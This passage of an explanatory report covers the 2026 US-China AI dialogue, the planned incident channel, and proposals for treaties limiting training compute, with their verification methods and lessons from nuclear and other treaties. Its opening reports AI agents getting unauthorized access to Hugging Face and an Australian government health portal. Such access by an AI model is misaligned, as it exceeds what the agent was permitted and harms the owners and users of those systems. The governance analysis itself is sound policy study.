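Governments got a more direct warning in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from several companies accessed outside computer systems without authorization. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

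Political pressure grew over the summer. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July, and on 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington the same day.

The two governments had agreed to talk about AI long before these incidents. Fudan University traces the idea to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held one round of talks in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department treated it mainly as a way to manage the technology's risks, while China seemed to value it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done. In November 2024 Biden and Xi also agreed that humans, not AI, should control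 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that two years had passed without another round, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

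Trade negotiators did most of the visible work that followed. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they also discussed AI. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The officials considered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

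### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
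| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

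This is mostly harmless, since American officials use the new term for ordinary AI as well. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. After an accident, a government that wanted to avoid reporting it could claim the system was not advanced enough to count. A more formal agreement would need to define the term.

The two texts make the same promises, but the governments want different things from the talks. On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The Trump administration has rejected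 global governance and wants a narrower conversation. Bessent suggested it might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both countries would benefit from preventing those dangers, and neither would have to let the other limit its research.

Neither government offered to slow down. Before the summit, Trump had asked American companies not to slow development, so that the United States would stay ahead of China. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi was more cautious and said that development must always remain under human control, but that does not require a country to slow down.

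### An incident channel without thresholds

The two governments have not explained which incidents would require a warning or what a warning must contain, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out. They have also not named the people who would operate the channel. Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested how it might work:

1. Each government would require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without this, officials might learn of an accident no sooner than the public.
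2. The two governments would agree on a threshold. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
3. Technical staff on each side would send and assess the warnings, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.
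4. The most dangerous cases, such as an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons, would go quickly to the two presidents.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. A low threshold would produce so many minor reports that staff might miss a serious one, and a rival would learn something about the sender's systems from each report. A high threshold would protect secrets better, but a government might not know until too late that an incident had crossed it. For example, an agent that has entered one website may be harmless or may be about to enter a hundred more.

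A warning about AI is also harder to believe than notice of a missile test, which the other country can check against its satellite and radar data. Suppose a government discovers an intrusion and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If a rival responsible for an accident always calls to explain, and an attacker makes the same claim half the time, a call should raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident only from one-half to two-thirds. If attackers always call too, the government learns nothing about motive from the call. The caller could provide better evidence by handing over the agent's records, but these might reveal how the caller's systems work. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

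A call can still be useful even if the government that receives it suspects a lie. It can help technicians find the agent and shut it out. Like the 1963 hotline, which also could not settle who was telling the truth, it lets the two governments talk before they retaliate.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Comparing test methods would be more useful than a general exchange of views because a laboratory might adopt a better test. However, Bessent did not propose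 that either country inspect the other's models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, just before the talks with Vladimir Putin that produced the declaration on nuclear weapons. The next day, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the two had agreed on military AI. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

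The broad version would require a human to take part in every military decision, so a drone could not choose and attack a target by itself. Under the narrow version, a human would only have to approve the start of a major operation. A president could then order an offensive and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Armies already start major operations on human orders, so the narrow version would require little change from either country.

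The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That sentence does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

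The Shenzhen understanding may go further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in February 2026, at a conference on military AI in Spain, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on human responsibility. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed it. Unless China confirms Bessent's account in writing, it is safer to treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American description of a conversation than as an agreement.

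### Chip restrictions on the same day

Both countries need advanced chips to train and run frontier AI, and the United States has tried for years to keep the best ones from China. On 16 November its Commerce Department moved to tighten these controls. The new restrictions, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-best class of AI chip, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence.

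China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the same article, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China.

Bessent saw no conflict between the chip restrictions and the talks. He argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government can want both a lead over its rival and a way to prevent accidents without contradiction, as both superpowers did after 1963. But while Washington accepts lost sales and Chinese retaliation to hold China back, it has so far made no comparable sacrifice to restrain itself.

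### Whether the talks have continued

It is unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November took place. The Korea Times took the September announcement to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and VOA reported that experts expected the round during or around the summit there. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account afterwards mentioned a pledge to cooperate more closely on AI, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of officials, a date for the next one or the opening of the incident channel.

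The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because they have yet to complete the tariff cuts they agreed on in September, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. At the summit, they could easily announce a date for AI talks, but agreeing on a threshold for warnings would be better evidence of progress, because technical officials on both sides would have to work out the details first.

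### Incidents, summits or trade

The two governments agreed to talk in 2023 and again in May 2026, before the break-ins of the summer, so those incidents cannot explain the decision. A more general worry about AI may have contributed. South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that the rapid spread of powerful systems had made both countries more concerned about misuse.

The incidents explain the warning channel better. China's announcement in May mentioned only a dialogue, while the September agreement, about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, added a channel for this kind of accident. The timing suggests that the break-in led to the channel but doesn't prove it. Chinese scholars had already proposed a way of communicating about AI incidents in May, and negotiators preparing for a summit often take up ideas that are already in circulation. The July break-in probably made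 such a proposal easier to defend in Washington, because a channel let Trump, who opposed new limits on AI, respond without accepting any.

Summit diplomacy best explains the timing. The two governments announced progress on AI around presidential meetings in San Francisco, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and the dialogue lapsed after 2024, when no meeting prompted them to continue it. Leaders who meet several times a year need something to announce, and an agreement to exchange views requires little of them. In September the governments announced it alongside Chinese purchases of American coal, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the loan of two pandas to an American zoo.

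Both presidents wanted the meetings to go well because of trade. Beijing hopes that good relations with Trump will slow further chip controls, and both sides want to avoid another tariff war. Trade is also why a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier negotiated about AI. The two countries could have had their truce without an AI agreement, but trade gave them a reason to be on good terms and a working group that could take on another subject.

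Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested in the VOA report that the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He thinks that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In that situation, the leading country fears losing its advantage, and the other fears that the gap will become permanent. More frightening incidents might persuade both governments to share warnings, but they might also persuade each that it needs better AI to defend itself.

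The next few months should make it clearer whether the AI talks depend on the trade truce or on fear of accidents. The new Congress takes office in January, and The Straits Times quotes an analyst who expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. If the truce breaks down and officials still set up the channel, fear of accidents must be influencing them more than it has so far. If China or the United States suspends the talks over a dispute about chips or tariffs, the talks probably depended on the truce.

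## Proposals for binding limits on AI

Researchers have gone much further than governments by drafting rules that would restrict what AI developers may build. Some want an agency to inspect AI companies, while others want a treaty that would halt the most advanced work for decades. No government has adopted these plans, but they show what the United States and China would have to give up and what they would have to disclose to each other.

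### An agency, a laboratory and a framework convention

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, as Klein and Patrick (2024) recount in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*.

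An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would set safety standards, inspect developers and report violations. But the IAEA can find a country at fault only because that country promised not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments have made no comparable promise about AI, so an international inspector who found a huge training run today would have no rule to judge it by.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), suggest how governments could make such rules. Governments would first sign a convention with broad aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI and reducing its global risks. They would then negotiate separate protocols with specific duties. The most urgent protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

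| Risk to the world | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country makes its own rules |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until better safety methods exist |

A political council would decide how much risk to accept, a scientific commission would assess the systems, and an agency would monitor compliance.

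The joint laboratory resembles the authority that American consultants proposed in 1946 to run every dangerous atomic plant. The laboratory would remove the competition that tempts companies and countries to neglect safety. But a spy could copy a trained AI model and leave the original in place, whereas a government that seized an atomic plant would have alarmed everyone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds that the laboratory might become powerful compared with its member states, which gives them a reason not to create it.

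The tiers also require a way to measure risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage. They want regulators to use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates until scientists agree. This is sensible if every government has already joined, but a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% may not join a system in which what it can build depends on another government's estimate of 12%.

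On both ozone and climate, governments first agreed a framework convention and then negotiated specific limits, but the limits were effective only on ozone. A framework convention therefore gives governments a place to negotiate limits but does not make them want any. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a hybrid that would cover AI broadly but include specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. At present, states might agree on little more than warning one another of incidents.

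Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that any single body could govern AI. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. Different bodies would assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits and deal with threats to security. Countries could start without a treaty, and a small group could go ahead where a larger one would be too slow. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and that a dissatisfied government could turn to a friendlier forum.

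This forecast has held up well. The summits, the UN panel, the Council of Europe's convention and the talks between the United States and China already form such a patchwork. It works well for sharing knowledge, where a missing country does little harm, but much less well for mutual restraint, because a developer bound by none of these bodies can undo the restraint of the rest.

### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

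The most detailed draft of a binding limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to restrict compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They count it in arithmetic operations:

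- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Companies have already released powerful models for anyone to download, so it is too late to ban the models themselves.

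The ban would apply well below the current frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues compare this to the naval treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. Within 120 days, every member would have to find and declare each cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24. A small company could therefore train modest models freely but could not easily reach that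 level in secret.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since better methods would let developers build more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limit last.

Some readers will fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, or impossible with present methods, the surveillance would still begin immediately, for a benefit that might never come.

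The approval rule makes cheating harder, but it also lets either country's inspectors refuse a medium-sized training run. China and the United States could use these refusals to delay products from each other's companies during trade disputes. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest that governments start with measures to build confidence.

### When a limit should end

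An AI limit needs a way to end, because the world would forgo medical and economic benefits for as long as it lasted. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole agreement. Their terms on ending mainly cover how a member can leave.

Finke wants a condition for ending the limit that tracks the real danger, that all members can check, and that leaves them enough freedom to be willing to sign. These aims conflict. Everyone can check a date, but a date has no connection to safety, and companies could spend the final months preparing to resume. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but a government that disagreed with the panel might ignore it. A long period without AI accidents would be some evidence of safety, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an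 accident.

Finke's solution is a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI that escapes human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose this period, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that members could stay ahead of an outside country that suddenly began to catch up.

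A reluctant member could easily escape the plan's limit by refusing every proposed condition and waiting for the limit to expire. Four months' notice is also very short if the United States or China leaves, because neither would need to build anything first. Either could finish a 100-day training run about seven months after giving notice. MIRI's draft has no fixed end, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. This removes the incentive to wait, but governments would have to give up far more when they sign.

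### What inspectors could check

AI models are software, but training the largest ones requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Most plans for verification therefore start with the chips, which few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

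| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns declared chips and where they are | Usable now for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres that nobody declared | Usable now |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a data centre has, and whether they are switched off | Usable now |
| Reports of large training runs | What developers say they plan to train | Usable now, but only as honest as the developer |
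| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Usable now, but unreliable in closed countries |
| Analysis of work on running chips | Whether they are training a new model or running an old one | Needs development |
| Locks and meters inside chips | Forbidden work, even from a distance | Probably two to five years away |

Under MIRI's draft, each member would list the type, number and location of its chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The registry would resemble the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their nuclear material. Other members would have to search for any chips that a government left off the list. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult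 to find.

Inspectors inside a data centre could easily confirm that the chips were off. If the chips were running, the inspectors would have to find out whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. One method, which would not detect work on undeclared chips, is for the operator to record every job and for the inspectors to repeat some of them and compare the results. If 1% of the records were false and the inspectors always recognised a false one, repeating 300 randomly chosen jobs would give them a 95% chance of catching at least one.

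The inspectors would also need to see code and data that companies and armies guard closely. The tradeoff between transparency and security arises again here, and it is worse than in a nuclear power station because the same data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data away and let sensitive sites rely more on automatic equipment. They also suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computers.

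Chips that enforced the rules themselves would reduce the need for on-site inspections. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines caps built into the hardware with a registry and identity checks on buyers. They concede that the hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that chips secure enough for governments that distrust each other would take two to five more years to develop. Governments would then need more time to replace the old chips or fit them with new controls.

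People could report violations that technical monitoring misses. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Their draft also includes protected channels through which employees could report violations. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had been expanding for about sixteen years before a senior scientist defected. An engineer in California has more reason to trust a promise of protection than an engineer in China, where the government controls the courts and the borders, so China might learn more from American whistleblowers than the United States would from Chinese ones.

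### The same result with fewer chips

A fixed limit on operations becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. Each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. In 100 days each chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. If efficiency triples each year, another developer could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the operations, or about 3,200 chips.

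Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and others of past progress in language models. That study's own margin of error ran from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold. Newer estimates vary widely too, partly because a method that saves a great deal on a huge model may save little on a small one. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed now | After two years | After four years |
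|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 29,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Threefold | 29,000 | 3,200 | 360 |
| Tenfold | 29,000 | 290 | 3 |

Intelligence agencies could probably find 29,000 chips in one place today. At the threefold annual rate, the same project would need only about 1,000 chips after three years, and agencies might miss it. After about seven years it would need 16, and MIRI's draft would not require the owner to declare that few. The limit itself would also become less effective, because in a little over four years a lawful run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 10^26 today. That would happen before Finke's five-year agreement expired.

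Plutonium is a much better basis for a rule than AI training compute. The IAEA can keep its plutonium threshold at 8 kg, but a compute threshold would have to be cut by two-thirds every year because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the compute limit whenever tests show that developers can match an older model with fewer operations. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limit at once for up to 30 days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree. But each reduction would bring more and smaller computers under control, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about machines that people keep at home. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. These restrictions would be the hardest part of their treaty to verify, because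 a researcher can think of a better method without a data centre, though testing it on a large model still takes many chips.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics of the comparison emphasise several differences, some more important than others.

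Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that companies competing for an advantage may undervalue national interests. Private development complicates a treaty but does not rule one out, since treaty inspectors have visited private chemical factories for nearly thirty years. AI companies would need a reason to cooperate, as chemical manufacturers had when they faced losing their exports.

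The commercial value of AI is a bigger obstacle to binding limits. Unlike a warhead, an AI model can earn billions of dollars and help doctors, farmers and programmers. A government that limits AI gives up economic growth as well as a military advantage, so the problem resembles limiting fossil fuels more than limiting missiles. Governments could promise members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. They can offer members of an AI treaty existing models and specialised tools, but the general-purpose systems the treaty forbids may be the ones that companies and voters want most.

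Copying a trained AI model has no close nuclear equivalent. A country that obtains a bomb design must still produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief who obtains a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Inspectors also cannot take back a model once someone has published it, so controls on training have to work before a dangerous model exists.

People also disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Hatz reports that several scholars contrast this lack of agreement with the reaction to Hiroshima. But in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both understood what the bomb could do and still could not agree to control it. Agreement about AI's danger may be necessary for a treaty, but the nuclear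 case gives no reason to think it would be enough.

The lack of a physical test matters more for some rules than for others. Fujimoto and Benz note that the sensors used under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous, so a rule against dangerous models would lead to endless disputes. Inspectors can, however, count chips. Mauricio Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks that counting them could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if governments prepare the methods in time.

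Hatz defends the comparison mainly by arguing that failures also teach something. According to another work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and Washington's rivals will not accept an AI plan that locks in its lead. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem by applying the same limits to the United States and China, but it does less for other countries. Only those two would start on the executive council, and countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips. India or France might well object to these terms, as China once objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

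### Deterrence or a lead

Some strategists prefer threats of sabotage to inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz describe it, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it could succeed. According to Hatz, the strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from rogue groups and making the United States more competitive.

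The approach is attractive because no country has to sign an agreement or trust an inspector. The United States and China already have spies and skilled hackers, and each has an obvious interest in stopping the other from gaining complete control.

But the plan would be harder to carry out than nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage would have to come before a rival succeeded, at a point that nobody knows how to identify. A forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, makes this objection and concludes that uncertainty would push states to strike early, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A government might attack a data centre that was only training a better chatbot, or wait until it was too late. If AI development came to require fewer chips, the targets would also be smaller and harder to find. The post recommends a shared AI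 programme under international supervision, but does not explain how rivals who fear each other that much would come to trust it.

Others think the safest course is for one side, usually their own, to stay ahead. The leader could use better AI to defend itself and could slow down without losing its lead when a system looked dangerous. Research that Hatz reviews gives this view some support, since it suggests that a race is especially risky when the competitors are closely matched. But the current lead is small, which would leave little time to solve a safety problem that researchers have so far failed to solve. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

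A country can also lose its lead to spies. The philosopher Toby Ord, another of the writers in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. And a lead over China would be no protection if an American system escaped its makers' control. Those who want to stay ahead can reply that a treaty would be worse if China cheated, since the United States would have given up its advantage for nothing. How much that should worry the United States depends largely on whether it could detect a secret project of a few thousand chips.

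MIRI's proposed treaty would rely on the threat of sabotage as a last resort. It would gather AI chips in known buildings, partly so that other members could disable them if one government tried to break out of the treaty. The treaty would define violations in advance, so a government would be less likely to attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. But it would also give each government a list of the other members' data centres, which it could use to plan an attack.

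## What studies of many treaties show

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded more because of cheap substitutes than because of its rules, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers therefore compare many treaties, or compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not. Larger samples help, but governments choose which treaties to join, and this can make a useless treaty look effective.

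### Who joins

The selection effect is the distortion that arises when states join mainly the treaties they would have complied with anyway. Suppose that 100 countries consider a treaty against nuclear weapons that will influence nobody. Twenty are tempted by the bomb, and each of these has a 10% chance of pursuing one in any year. The other 80 never would. The treaty attracts 72 of the 80 but only 8 of the 20:

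| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Not tempted | 72 | 8 |
| Tempted | 8 | 12 |
| Expected number pursuing a bomb in a year | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Share pursuing a bomb in a year | 1% | 6% |

Members pursue the bomb at a sixth of the outsiders' rate, and 99% of them comply, although the treaty has changed nothing.

This is a reason to distrust simple comparisons, but it does not show that treaties are useless. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins make this point in *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They regard joining as a burdensome step that generally only a government intending to comply would take. Kaplow (2015) adds that treaties which only sort governments can still matter, because several of them together reveal what each government wants. In the example, a member has a 10% chance of being tempted by the bomb and an outsider has a 60% chance,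 so a neighbour that knew this could worry less about the members.

### Easy promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, reported that governments mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes breaches. They blamed most lapses on vague wording, weak administration or social and economic change, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions.

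Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the compliance record but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that seldom rehearses can still make few mistakes if it plays easy music, and governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with. The important measure is a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

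Deeper treaties need harsher punishment whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of complying. Suppose a shallow treaty is worth 10 a year to each member, and a member that cheats gains an extra 5 before the others notice. The others can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the treaty for one year, because the cheater would lose 10. If a deeper treaty is worth 30 a year but cheating brings an extra 100, the others must threaten to suspend it for at least four years.

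In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts them by 5% will hold if each side answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The early missile treaties fit this argument well. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40% by 1985, and its total nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Both had been planning increases of roughly that size. The treaties of 1987 and 1991 made real cuts without formal penalties, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons soon disappeared. Their doubt is fair for the 1991 treaty but less convincing for the 1987 one, because the Soviet Union signed it four years before breaking up and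 destroyed the missiles while it still existed.

They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because many countries were already prepared to cut CFCs. This was true of the United States, but China and India joined only after rich countries offered to pay, so money can also deepen a treaty.

Trade is their best example of enforcement getting stronger as agreements demand more. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation can go ahead unless every member objects. That arrangement still depended on its strongest member, the United States, which disabled the appeals stage in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

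Not all breaches were innocent. Between the world wars, Japan and Italy built cruisers about 20% heavier than they had announced, which is hard to blame on vague treaty wording. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Hearing about a new warship would not have revealed its weight, even if the British Admiralty was right that it would soon hear of one.

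### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The researchers looked for every quantitative study of treaties among more than two countries. From about 24,000 records they kept 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. One of the researchers told Nautilus that these covered 53 treaties. They published their plan in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose the main comparisons after seeing the results.

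To compare studies of outcomes as different as child labour, trade and pollution, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut emissions by 6%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, would have a Z of 2, and so would one that raised trade by 40% with a standard error of 20 points. Z therefore shows how clearly a study distinguished an effect from zero, but it is a poor measure of how large or valuable the effect was. It also rises with the amount of data. Four times as many independent observations would halve the standard error and give the same 6% cut a Z of 4.

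Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Trade economists can draw on yearly records for thousands of pairs of countries, so part of the difference may come from better data. But trade treaties can also be expected to work better, because a government can punish a country that cheats by withdrawing a tariff concession. It can't punish a country for torture by breaking the human rights treaty itself.

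Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, explain the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties from economic organisations did better than those from United Nations agencies, and effects seemed to shrink as more countries negotiated. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. But a treaty's subject, forum and penalties tend to vary together, so 53 treaties are too few to separate their effects with confidence.

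Some results were the opposite of the treaties' aims. The studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments join human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. But the evidence that the convention harmed children is weak, because nearly every country joined within a few years, which left hardly any non-members for comparison.

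### Enforcement and the missing security treaties

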